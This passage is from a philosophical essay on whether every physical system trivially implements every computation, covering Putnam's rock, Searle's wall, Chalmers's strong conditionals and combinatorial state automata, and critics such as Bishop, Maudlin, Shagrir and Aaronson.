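Chalmers gives an example of how much this still allows. One automaton outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and zero at the end, whatever the result. Suppose someone types 7 into a box that only shows zero. Over the next seven minutes the box, like the rock, passes through seven regions. We can let s1 stand for "received 7" and s2 for "divided by 2, remainder 1". The next four regions stand for division by 3, 4, 5 and 6, with remainders of 1, 3, 2 and 1, and s7 stands for "prime". By Putnam's reasoning, the box has tested 7 and found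 it prime.

Putnam concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism", the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists believed they had improved on behaviourism by considering what happens between input and output. On their view, two creatures could respond identically to everything and still differ mentally if they arrived at their responses by different steps. But if anything with the right inputs and outputs goes through every possible series of intermediate steps, only behaviour can distinguish one creature from another.

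Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, applies this to a rock and a person. They would have the same internal organisation, and the only relevant difference would be that the person has sense organs and muscles. Cognitive scientists would also lose much of their subject because, as Sprevak notes, they often disagree about the computations inside the mind and not its inputs and outputs.

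### What Putnam and Searle wanted to show about minds

Putnam was attacking a view he had helped create in the 1960s, that minds are a matter of computational organisation. If the right computation is enough for a mind and a rock performs every computation, then the rock has a mind. Shagrir points out that each human brain would also have every possible mind at once. Putnam concluded from his theorem that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of the mind.

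The problem would also affect explanations that have nothing to do with minds. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes about four times as long to sort a list that is twice as long. The usual explanation is that it runs selection sort rather than a faster method called mergesort. If the laptop runs both, this explains nothing. Similarly, whichever path a robot took through an obstacle course, we could find a path-finding program that would have sent it that way. We could therefore explain any of the robot's past movements but would have no grounds for predicting the next one.

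Searle was arguing against the claim that the brain is a digital computer, which many cognitive scientists treated as a factual hypothesis, like the claim that the heart is a pump. Engineers define a carburettor by the physical effect it produces, so it can't be made from just any material. But they define a computer by its 0s and 1s, and Searle argues that a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. We could find an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair unless someone used it as one. He thinks the same is true of computers.

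Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation, such as one requiring causal relations between a program's states, would probably stop the wall from counting as a word processor. But he does not think this would rescue the hypothesis about the brain, because the states would still depend on an outside interpretation.

The wall example gives this conclusion little support. Sprevak points out that whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on anyone judging that it does. On the simple mapping account, the wall would run WordStar even in an empty building, so computation would be universal without being a matter of interpretation. Searle needs the separate premise that a pattern of events becomes a computation only when someone uses or interprets it as one. If that premise is true, Flint could not establish that there was a computation in his shipping container without first finding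 a user, but his definition of knowledge can't presuppose agents.

### Are the rock's states too unnatural?

Some critics object that a and b are not genuine states of the rock. The configurations in a may have nothing in common except that the rock passed through them in odd-numbered minutes.

However, a ban on disjunctive states would also rule out many states that scientists and engineers rely on. The molecules of a warm rock can have the same total thermal energy in a vast number of configurations, and the rock has that much energy when it is in any one of them. The temperature of a gas is disjunctive in the same sense. Sprevak's other examples include electric charge and the states of an ordinary PC, which may consist of signals in different components at different locations. Chalmers mentions computers with virtual memory, which store a value wherever there is free space, so the same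 value can be in different places at different times.

Thermal energy still differs from Putnam's a in an obvious way. A physicist can use a general rule to work out the thermal energy of a rock she has never seen before, but to decide whether a configuration belongs to a, she would need a record of what one particular rock did during seven minutes. Sprevak therefore restates the complaint as the claim that only some disjunctions are a legitimate basis for computation, which leaves the critic to say which ones. Chalmers doubts that any objective division between natural and unnatural states could settle this, and he thinks the division would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Other philosophers have tried to identify the legitimate disjunctions by physical similarity or by the length of the description that a mapping needs.

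The complaint is a good reason to distrust Putnam's mapping, but it doesn't show a mistake in his use of the simple mapping account, which has no rule against unnatural groupings. To say that a laptop computes things a rock doesn't, one must add such a rule or some other condition. Sprevak concludes that the account can't be right as it stands. Curtis-Trudel lists seven kinds of condition that philosophers have proposed, including causal, mechanistic and pragmatic ones, and finds no clear winner. He argues that computation need not be trivial even if everything implements everything. In his view, a claim about what a system computes is always relative to a way of describing the system that the context supplies, so the mere existence of a mapping is not enough.

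## Does it help to ask what the system would have done?

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's table in circumstances that never arose. A rock that alternated between Putnam's states a and b for seven minutes might have behaved differently if a cloud had covered the sun.

### One run is not enough

Suppose someone had kicked the rock into the shade at 12:03:30. The rock was then in region s4, which is part of b, and should have moved to a at 12:04. But after the kick its atoms would have taken a different path, probably through configurations in neither a nor b, because Putnam's groups contain only those the rock actually went through that afternoon. Being in b therefore doesn't reliably lead to a. Putnam can't avoid this by choosing an undisturbed rock, since his proof relies on outside influences to keep the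 rock from repeating a configuration.

Chalmers also objects that Putnam ignores the rows of the table that a run never uses. Division by 54 has 54 possible remainders, from 0 to 53, and a full table gives the next remainder for each. Dividing 1 by 54 takes a machine through only four of them. If it had started from 2, it would have gone to 20, then 38, then back to 2. The rock that "computed" 1/54 has no states that stand for 2, 20 or 38. We could assign some unused configurations to these remainders, but would have no reason to think that a rock in the configurations for 2 would move on to those for 20.

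A trace is the list of states that an automaton goes through on a particular run. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says that Putnam matched the rock to a trace and not to the automaton. A pupil who copies the digits of 1/54 from a neighbour also produces the right trace, but may not know how to divide 2 by 54. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that computers are useful tools only because they would also reliably give the right results for other inputs.

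### Strong conditionals

Chalmers therefore rewrites the definition of implementation with what he calls strong conditionals. A strong conditional says that if the system were in state p, it would move to state q, however it came to be in p. For an automaton without inputs, his definition requires a mapping f from the system's physical states onto the automaton's states such that, for every transition P → Q in the table,

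if the system is in a state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

"Onto" means that every state of the automaton has at least one physical counterpart, including states the actual run never reaches. The conditional must also hold for every row of the table. If we read it as a material conditional, it holds automatically for the unused rows, because a rock that is never in the state for 2 can't provide a counterexample.

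Putnam had already responded to a different requirement, that the rock would not have gone into state b if it had not been in state a. David Lewis's theory of causation requires counterfactuals of this kind. To judge one, we have to consider the possible worlds where the rock is not in a that are most similar to the actual world. Putnam replied that similarity between possible worlds is even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain.

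A strong conditional covers all the situations in which the system is in state a, whether or not they resemble what happened, so it doesn't require ranking them by similarity. Chalmers compares it to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions. He leaves open whether the conditional must hold in all situations or only in most, and whether to make an exception for extraordinary surroundings. If the conditional can have exceptions, a laptop that a cosmic ray occasionally disturbs could still count as a computer.

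Flint's condition for a digital abstraction layer is already a strong conditional, because it also covers configurations the system never visits. If a contrived grouping can satisfy strong conditionals, his definition is vulnerable to contrived groupings too.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers himself describes such a grouping. It requires a system with a clock and a dial. The clock is a subsystem that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. The dial is a subsystem with as many states as we need, and it stays in whichever one someone puts it in. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both. For example, radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock might serve as dial positions.

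He proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. For example, suppose an automaton's states are the possible remainders after division by 6, and each remainder r leads to the remainder of 10r. Then 1 leads to 4, 5 leads to 2, and 3 leads to 0, while 4, 2 and 0 each lead to themselves. Let [i,j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. With the dial at 1, the system goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, which we label 1, 4, 4 and so on. This sequence leaves out 5, so we label [1,2] with 5 and the states that follow it with 2. To include 3, we use a third dial position, labeling [1,3] with 3 and the states that follow it with 0.

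| Dial position | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/6 = 0.1666… |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5/6 = 0.8333… |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The physical state that stands for the remainder 4 is "[2,1] or [3,1] or [4,1]". Suppose the dial is at 1, so the system only ever computes 1/6. If someone had instead put the system in [1,2], which stands for 5, the clock would have advanced, the dial would have stayed put, and the system would have entered [2,2], which stands for 2. A kick or a cloud would have made no difference. The same procedure works for any automaton without inputs, because each new dial position accounts for at least one missing state.

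The last column of clock states is a small problem because nothing in the table follows [4,1]. Chalmers solves it by giving the clock infinitely many states, which he considers not especially unrealistic for a continuous system.

This grouping also satisfies Flint's condition, whatever the rest of the system is doing. (Any spare dial positions can repeat the labels of the first row.) The system therefore has a digital abstraction layer that divides by 6, even though it consists of a clock that would tick the same way if we had labelled it for another calculation.

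A ban on labelling things after the event would not help here. In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang discuss a proposal by the philosopher Jack Copeland that includes such a ban. The ban excludes Putnam's rock, because nobody could have listed its seven regions at noon. But anyone who knows how the clock runs can fill in the table before the clock starts.

Chalmers accepts the result and attributes it to the type of automaton. Without inputs, an automaton consists only of unbranching paths that end in loops. The three rows of the table contain the entire structure of division by 6, which is simple enough for a clock and a dial to match. He argues that an automaton this simple could not describe a mind. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but unlike them, he would have acted differently if the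 world had gone differently.

### Systems that remember their inputs

A clock can't track an automaton whose next state depends on its input, because the clock moves to the same next state whatever the input. In the ticket dispenser example, clock state 1 could stand for "nothing paid". A coin should then take the dispenser to "one coin paid", while the refund button should leave it at "nothing paid". The clock moves to state 2 in both cases, so state 2 would have to stand for both "one coin paid" and "nothing paid".

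The conflict arises because different inputs lead to the same physical state. Chalmers removes it by adding an input memory, a subsystem that enters a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs. A paper strip would do, if a punch made a round hole in it for each coin and a square hole for each press of the refund button. We label the blank strip "nothing paid" and work out the other labels from the dispenser's table:

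| Inputs recorded on the strip | State of the dispenser |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing paid |
| Coin | One coin paid |
| Refund | Nothing paid |
| Coin, coin | Nothing paid |
| Coin, refund | Nothing paid |
| Refund, coin | One coin paid |
| Refund, refund | Nothing paid |

In general, let δ(S,i) be the state that the automaton enters from state S on input i. We give the blank record the automaton's starting state and define every longer record's label by

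f(record followed by i) = δ(f(record), i).

Each record has only one label, because it can arise in only one way, from one shorter record and one further input. The equation also guarantees the strong conditionals. For any record on the strip and any next input, the new record has the label that the automaton's table requires. Some automata have states that no sequence of inputs can reach from the start, such as an "out of order" state that only an engineer can set. For those automata we use a dial, as before, and begin a new family of records at each extra position of the dial.

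The labels don't change the system's outputs, so the system must already give the right output for every possible sequence of inputs. A system that does this and contains an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Without a memory, Putnam's construction covers only the inputs the system actually receives, although he claimed the result for any system with the right behaviour.

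Suppose Chalmers's box, which shows zero whatever number it receives, contains a strip that records the number and adds a stroke for each minute in which nobody types anything. "7 and one stroke" stands for "divided 7 by 2, remainder 1", and "9 and two strokes" stands for "divided 9 by 3, remainder 0". As before, typing 7 takes the box through the steps of finding that 7 is prime, but typing 9 instead would have taken it through the steps of finding that 9 is not. With a dial for any unreachable states, the box implements the prime-testing automaton that outputs zero whatever the result. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive but writes that "it seems that we are stuck with it".

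One might object that the strip has no effect on the display. Chalmers considers requiring a system's states to be causally relevant to what it does, but he sees a problem with this rule. It would also exclude the calculations of a machine that really divided 7 by each smaller number and then always showed zero, because they would have no effect on its display.

Functionalism still has a problem if minds are automata of this kind, because two people who would behave identically in every situation would implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera to record their inputs and a dial in their pocket. Chalmers gives a second argument that this view leads to behaviourism. By a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler automaton. The prime tester and the zero box, for instance, both reduce to a single state that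 outputs zero. If we regard any structure beyond the simplest automaton that produces the behaviour as mere detail, then only the behaviour matters. Chalmers concludes that functionalists must either reject this view of the extra structure or stop using such automata to describe minds. He then proposes combinatorial state automata, whose states have separate parts.

### Can an unused branch matter?

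Strong conditionals make what a system computes depend partly on things that never happen. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that this dependence can't be what makes a system conscious. He begins with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a brake holds it. Its transition table branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if the brake is off for seven steps, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A counter can match that sequence, and so can a rock under Putnam's mapping. Bishop claims only that every open system implements the trace of a program on a given input over a finite period.

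Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at a red square and, we suppose, has a vivid experience of red. Its input stays fixed. At each point where its program could branch, an engineer deletes a sequence of states that the robot would not have entered anyway, until the program has only one path left. If strong conditionals matter to consciousness, the experience must fade or vanish during the deletions. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a sequence that neither would have used. Bishop finds it implausible that such a deletion could affect experience, so he concludes that the final robot sees red if the original does. A rock that matches the same trace would then see red too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses this argument and extends its conclusion to clouds, rivers and the economy.

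In a reply on his website, Chalmers says that the deletions would plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs and other cognitive states. Bishop had adapted a thought experiment of Chalmers's in which an engineer replaces parts of a brain while its cognitive states remain the same. The comparison fails if those states disappear. Bishop also describes a robot whose faulty camera link always supplies an image of a red square. Its experience should continue because its program is intact, even though it has lost its sensitivity to the world. Chalmers responds that the internal processes are what need to be sensitive to change. A blind person still has such processes, unlike a humanoid that can only go through one preset series of brain states.

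Deleting a branch that a program never takes is also a physical change, because the branch occupies memory cells and erasing it rearranges their electrons. The program's activity on this input stays the same. Bishop's argument therefore has to assume that only a machine's activity matters to experience, and not what the machine is disposed to do.

*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin 1989) makes this assumption explicit. Maudlin holds that a person's experience at a given time depends entirely on their brain activity at that time, so an inert object with no causal connection to that activity can't change the experience. His example is Olympia, a machine made of water tanks and a hose. The hose moves past the tanks, filling some and emptying others in an order that matches the steps of a program on one particular tape. Olympia would do the same whatever was on the tape, so it is not running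 the program. Maudlin then attaches spare machinery that would take over if the tape were different. On the actual tape this machinery never moves, but its presence makes the strong conditionals true. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, attaching the spare machinery makes Olympia conscious, which contradicts the assumption. Maudlin concludes that an acceptable computational theory of consciousness is impossible.

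*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) replies that in a real computation the input must actively cause what the machine does, a condition that Olympia does not meet. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein (2019) points out that Maudlin already assumes suitable counterfactual restrictions prevent complex objects from implementing every automaton. Maudlin's objection is about consciousness, and it gives no reason to return to the simple mapping account of implementation.

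Neither argument has much force against using strong conditionals to define knowledge. Suppose we show Bishop's original robot a red square or a green one with equal probability, and its memory correctly registers which. The memory then has one bit of mutual information with the colour. The clockwork robot goes through its "red" sequence in front of either square, so its memory has zero bits of mutual information with the colour. The same is true of the robot with the faulty camera link, even if it is having a vivid experience of red. A measure of knowledge based on mutual information therefore already depends on branches that a particular run does not use.

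### How much do strong conditionals exclude?

We can compare the number of automata a system implements with the number it could implement if we rewired it. The device that moves from x to x + 2 mod 8 has eight configurations. If we disregard the names of states, there are 1,501 automata without inputs that have eight states or fewer, and we could wire an eight-configuration device to implement any one of them. The 16 layers of the x + 2 device yield only nine different automata: single loops of one, two or four states, and pairs of such loops.

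Larger automata leave even less freedom. If an automaton has as many states as the system has configurations, each configuration must stand for a different state, so the system can implement only one such automaton. With 100 configurations, there are more than 10⁴² automata of that size. Adding inputs also increases the number of automata the system doesn't implement. There are 951 automata with exactly eight states and no inputs, but at least 6.9 billion with two possible inputs at each step. A device with eight configurations implements only one of these once we fix which physical input stands for which of the automaton's inputs.

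Strong conditionals thus exclude all but a tiny fraction of the automata that a system's configurations would otherwise allow. This is compatible with Chalmers's proofs, because his systems have far more configurations than the automata have states. Extra configurations are easy to add. A paper strip with 100 holes, each round or square, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, which is more than 10³⁰. A system can therefore implement only a tiny fraction of the large automata and still implement every small one. So strong conditionals don't provide an account that assigns each system just one computation, or only a handful.

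Campbell and Yang accept that strong conditionals still let every deterministic system compute something. If a giant hand moved the planets to new positions, they would then move as the laws of motion imply, so by this standard the solar system computes those laws. Campbell and Yang grant that this is not what people ordinarily mean by computing, but think it may still be the right notion for a theory of the mind. On their view, finding some computation in a region of Flint's shipping container would be no evidence of knowledge, since every deterministic region has one, and any evidence would have to come from which computation it was.

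Searle's wall is no longer a word processor under these rules, because it doesn't produce text in response to keystrokes. Typing on it also wouldn't leave a separate, lasting mark for every possible sequence of keys. But Flint's computer that only stores its camera images is an input memory, at least until its disk is full. His definition doesn't require a layer to have particular outputs, so we only need to match the internal steps. For any deterministic program that could run on the same images, such as one that builds a model of human psychology, we can group the stored image sequences by the state the program would have reached after processing them. The groups then follow the program's table, and would have done so for any other images the camera might have taken. Strong conditionals therefore don't distinguish a computer that builds a model from one that only stores the data.

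## Does it help to require separate interacting parts?

The states of an ordinary automaton have no parts, so we can match each one to a device's whole record of inputs. This lets a device that only stores its inputs count as running almost any program. Chalmers therefore proposes describing minds and computers with combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists. A state of the Game of Life has one entry for each cell. A state of a Turing machine has one entry for each square of the tape and another for the head, which reads and writes.

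In general, a state is a list [S₁, …, Sₙ] whose components can each take a finite number of values. Each component has its own rule, which works out its next value from the whole of the old list and the current input I:

Sᵢ′ = δᵢ(S₁, …, Sₙ, I).

To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component. For every region i there must be a function fᵢ that says which value of the component each physical state of the region stands for. If the regions are in states s₁, …, sₙ and the input is one that stands for I, this must cause each region to enter a state sᵢ′ such that

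fᵢ(sᵢ′) = δᵢ(f₁(s₁), …, fₙ(sₙ), I).

This is a strong conditional, and it covers every combination of the regions' states, including combinations that never occur together.

### Two cells and a stopwatch

An automaton with no inputs could have two cells, A and B, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, A takes B's previous value, and B becomes 1 if exactly one of the two cells held a 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from A = 0 and B = 1, the cells cycle through three states. If both cells hold 0, they stay that way.

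We can also treat each list as a single, undivided state. Sprevak shows that this takes no more than a change of notation, since we can write any list as one number. Here the number is 2ᴬ × 3ᴮ, which turns the four lists into 1, 2, 3 and 6. The result is an ordinary automaton, and Chalmers's clock-and-dial method applies to it. A stopwatch that counts ticks forever, with an on/off switch glued to its back, is enough:

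| A, B now | As one number | A, B next | Stopwatch and switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 1 | On, at tick 1, 4, 7, … |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 1, 0 | On, at tick 2, 5, 8, … |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 1 | On, at tick 3, 6, 9, … |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | Off, at any tick |

On this mapping, A = 1 means "on, at tick 2, 3, 5, 6, …" and B = 1 means "on, at tick 1, 2, 4, 5, …". All the strong conditionals hold. But each cell's value depends on both the stopwatch and the switch, which the rule about regions forbids. If the stopwatch alone represented A and the switch alone represented B, the mapping would fail, because B has to change and the switch never moves by itself.

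Two stopwatches come closer. Suppose the first stands for cell A, with the values 0, 1, 1 at ticks 1, 2 and 3, and the second stands for cell B, with the values 1, 1, 0. Both patterns repeat. If the stopwatches start together, they go through the right sequence. But if someone sets the first to tick 1 and the second to tick 3, both cells hold 0 and should stay at 0, yet one tick later both hold 1.

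Relabelling the ticks would not help, because A's next value has to equal B's present value. Suppose the first stopwatch starts at the same tick in two trials, while the second starts at a tick that stands for 0 in one trial and at a tick that stands for 1 in the other. The first stopwatch moves to the same next tick in both trials, so that tick would have to stand for 0 in one and for 1 in the other. A system can satisfy the rule only if something, such as a wire, makes A's region respond to B's.

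Chalmers considers giving every component its own input memory, but this fails for the same reason. This matters for Flint's computer that only stores its camera images, because strong conditionals alone were not enough to distinguish it from one that builds a model. Suppose the model has one component for whether a person is annoyed and another for whether they are about to switch the robot vacuum off, and the second depends on the first. A recorder could keep a complete copy of the images for each component. If we altered the first copy so that it stood for "annoyed", the second copy would not change as a result, so the recorder does not implement the model.

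It still implements the same program described as one undivided automaton, so only someone who describes the model by its parts can draw the distinction. The rule also doesn't exclude the imprints of stray light. If we divide a computer's metal case into tiny cubes and treat the exact state of each cube as a component, the cubes are separate regions and affect their neighbours. Only Chalmers's requirement that components have finitely many values rules this out, and that limit can be as high as we like.

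### How large would a false implementation have to be?

Chalmers found a contrived system that passes his own test. In a two-cell version, each region contains a string of symbols, and at each step both regions replace their contents with the first region's string followed by the second's. If the regions contain "0" and "1", both contain "01" after one step and "0101" after two. As long as the join is marked, we can split each new string into the two strings the regions contained a step earlier, and work out its label from their labels and the automaton's rules. This works for any combination of strings, so the strong conditionals hold.

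The strings double in length at every step. With three components they triple, and Chalmers calculates that after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. With a billion components, after nine steps each string would have more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could implement a complex automaton in this way.

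His calculation is a stronger defence against triviality for large automata than for small ones. The two-cell automaton needs only 1,024 symbols in each region after ten steps, so someone could build the device and run it for that long. The strings also grow more slowly if each component depends on only a few others. When every component depends on itself and two neighbours, the strings triple in length at each step, however many components there are.

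*Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* (Brown 2012) suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones Chalmers introduced these automata to avoid. The ten-step device supports this for small automata and short runs. Chalmers's argument from size is still a very strong objection to the claim that a rock implements a mind.

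The argument also assumes that a region of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. Chalmers did not assume this about clocks. He thought that most continuous systems probably contain clocks with infinitely many states. If a particle's position had unlimited precision, its decimal places could store a string of any length. Shagrir cites a 1990 result by Christopher Moore, who embedded a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, in the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors, with the digits of the particle's position as the machine's tape. In practice, the slightest disturbance would scramble all but the first few digits. So the argument needs a limit on precision as well as on size, and requiring the computation to tolerate noise would provide one.

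Chalmers thinks that even an impossibly large record-keeper should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he does not say what makes a mechanism uniform and leaves the problem open.

### What counts as a separate part?

The rule about regions contributes most to blocking trivial implementations, but Chalmers admits that it may be too strict for computers with virtual memory, where a value has no fixed place. He suggests that such a machine implements a larger automaton, with components for the pointers that record where each value is, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this automaton to the original one.

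Sprevak's other examples are harder to treat this way. A radio system can carry two components on different frequencies in the same space. Early computers stored data in mercury delay lines, tubes in which many pulses travelled along the same path and only their timing distinguished them. Chalmers allows that some weaker kind of independence might replace the requirement of separate regions. Requiring every combination of values to be possible isn't enough, because the stopwatch and switch have a setting for all four combinations of A and B. Sprevak is right that the account is incomplete until someone says what independence is. He thinks independence depends on what the physical features represent.

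Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions would not exclude a rock. We choose as many neighbouring regions of the rock as the automaton has components. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any automaton we like, and we can treat whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs. Together the regions then go through the right lists in the right order. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend this to other circumstances, but he does not show how. The two-cell example suggests that it is hard. Whatever crosses the border would have to differ whenever B's value differs, for every physical state that stands for either value. Putnam's construction does not ensure this, because it only sorts the states the rock passes through in one afternoon. If each region passed its entire record across the border, the doubling strings would return. The objection does not succeed against Chalmers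 unless someone shows how to extend the construction to other circumstances.

Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, offers a new definition of implementation. According to Shagrir, Scheutz thinks the problem comes from the freedom to group physical states, and he takes the groups from an established physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits. These groups determine a characteristic automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure at that level. The system implements another automaton only if that automaton is no more complex than the characteristic one.

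A system can have extra causal structure that makes no difference to what it computes. For example, a wheel with six positions marked A, B, A, B, A, B and a switch that flips between A and B can match each other step for step forever, so the two count as computationally alike.

How much a rock implements depends on the choice of physical theory. It implements very little relative to circuit theory, but might implement a great deal relative to quantum mechanics. Shagrir thinks an engineer can choose a theory by considering what a machine is for, but someone who wants to explain minds as computations can't assume purposes from the start. Flint has the same problem, since his definition can't presuppose agents. Scheutz's proposal blocks contrived groupings, but Flint still needs a reason to prefer one physical theory to another.

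### Is one type of automaton enough?

Chalmers claims that we can translate any other model of computation into a combinatorial state automaton and apply his definition to the translation. Sprevak replies that a translation can preserve a machine's results without preserving its method. A Turing machine has a head that controls the process and a tape that stores data, and engineers may build these from different components, such as a processor and a memory bank. In the translation, both become entries in one list. The head can also get from square 1 to square 15,000 only by passing over every square in between, whereas a combinatorial state automaton can access any entry directly.

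Chalmers's account can answer part of this complaint. It lets us require that a component depend only on the few others named in its rule, so the translation can include the restriction to neighbouring squares. Sprevak responds that this puts a feature of the machine's design into its program. We could mark which rules belong to the design and which components hold data, but that would rebuild the Turing machine inside the other model. We would also need different marks for MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, in which outputs depend continuously on inputs and no clock coordinates the parts.

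Brown adds that combinatorial state automata are too powerful, since they can perform any computation in a single step. A rule may depend on the whole list, so it could replace a pair of thousand-digit numbers with their product without any of the steps of multiplication. He also argues that, without further restrictions, these automata can "compute" things that no Turing machine can. This second problem does not affect the finite lists that Chalmers concentrates on, because a Turing machine can look up the answers in a large enough table. Miłkowski (2011) thinks the account is too narrow for the behavioural sciences because it leaves out timing, which can matter a great deal in research on cognition.

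Chalmers published a reply to his critics in 2012, and Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) cites him from that year as calling for a more pluralistic approach to computation. A pluralist accepts Sprevak's point about generality but can still require that the parts of a Turing machine, or of any other model, correspond to separate physical parts that affect each other in the right way. Flint's definition requires even less, because it depends only on whether a grouping predicts its own future, not on which method the system uses.

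### One gate, two computations

Shagrir raises a different worry, which does not depend on strange groupings. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case.

Suppose that only a high voltage counts as 1. The gate then outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise, so it is an AND gate. If medium and high voltages both count as 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The order of the inputs makes no difference, which leaves six cases:

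| Inputs | Output | Only high is 1 (AND) | Medium and high are 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both groupings use simple ranges of voltage with gaps between them, much as ordinary chips do. They cover every possible pair of inputs, and applying them doesn't require knowing the gate's history. Each gives a valid implementation by Chalmers's standards.

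The same thing happens in larger circuits. To add two binary digits, engineers use an AND gate for the carried digit and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, for the other digit. Shagrir builds this adder from the gate above and a second gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The circuit is an adder if medium counts as 0, but a pair of OR gates if medium counts as 1. When both inputs are at 5 volts, which is medium, the circuit adds 0 and 0 to get 00, and at the same time each OR gate turns 1 and 1 into 1.

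We can't change the grouping partway through a chain to treat one gate as AND and the next as OR, because each gate's output is the next one's input. But Shagrir describes a third kind of gate that is an AND gate on either grouping. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. A chain of four gates that alternates this kind with the first kind computes AND, AND, AND, AND on one grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that someone could use gates like these to build a circuit of any size that implements two different automata with the same number of gates.

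Chalmers had already accepted that one system can implement several automata, and he thinks triviality is a threat only if every system implements every automaton. Shagrir agrees that very few systems implement a complex combinatorial state automaton. Scheutz could say that the gate's characteristic automaton has three values, but Shagrir points out that any system that implements it also implements AND and OR. The reply to Putnam therefore still works, but a system can have more than one robust digital layer.

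This affects how much the gate knows. Suppose two doors are each shut, ajar or wide open, independently and with equal probability, and a sensor on each door sends the gate a low, medium or high voltage accordingly. Under the AND grouping, the output shows whether both doors are wide open, and its mutual information with whether both are shut is only about 0.02 bits. Under the OR grouping, the output shows exactly whether both are shut, which is about 0.50 bits. So how much the gate's digital layer knows about whether the doors are shut depends on which grouping we use.

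We might always choose the finest layer, which here distinguishes all three voltages and so includes the information in both groupings. But whenever two groupings are layers, the grouping that keeps the distinctions of both is also a layer, so without a limit we would end up distinguishing the position of every electron again. Scheutz's limit would be the distinctions made in circuit theory. Or we could give up the idea that a region has one amount of knowledge. Chalmers similarly suggests ascribing mental properties to a system paired with an automaton, not to the system alone. By the same reasoning, a claim that knowledge is accumulating in part of Flint's shipping container would be incomplete until someone specified the layer.

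## What else could rule out contrived mappings?

Even if we require separate interacting parts, Flint's image recorder still implements any program that we describe as one undivided automaton. Several other proposals restrict the mapping itself or the kinds of systems it can apply to. A few philosophers think contrived mappings need no restriction because they are harmless.

### When the mapping does the work

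In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) replaces the rock with Niagara Falls. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states of the water lead to different final states. We can then pick any six initial states, number them 1 to 6, and number their final states 1 to 6 in any order. Under one numbering, the waterfall multiplies each number by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 7, and under another it subtracts each number from 7.

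| Initial state | Its number, x | Final state | Number for "remainder of 3x" | Number for "7 − x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | t1 | 3 | 6 |
| s2 | 2 | t2 | 6 | 5 |
| s3 | 3 | t3 | 2 | 4 |
| s4 | 4 | t4 | 5 | 3 |
| s5 | 5 | t5 | 1 | 2 |
| s6 | 6 | t6 | 4 | 1 |

Anyone could fill in the last two columns without looking at the water. With enough states, the numbers could stand for chess positions and good moves, so the waterfall would count as a chess player.

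Aaronson replies by asking how someone would use the waterfall to choose a move. They would need one procedure for turning a chess position into a state of the water, and another for reading a good move off the state that follows. Computer scientists call this a reduction from one problem to the other, and require both procedures to be efficient.

For a laptop with a chess program, the procedures are simple. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so four bits describe a square and 256 bits describe the board, with a few more for details such as whose turn it is. The program's answer is a move, which needs six bits for the square a piece leaves and six for the square it enters. Translating into and out of this code requires a small table and no skill at chess. If we installed a weaker program, the moves would get worse even though the translation stayed the same.

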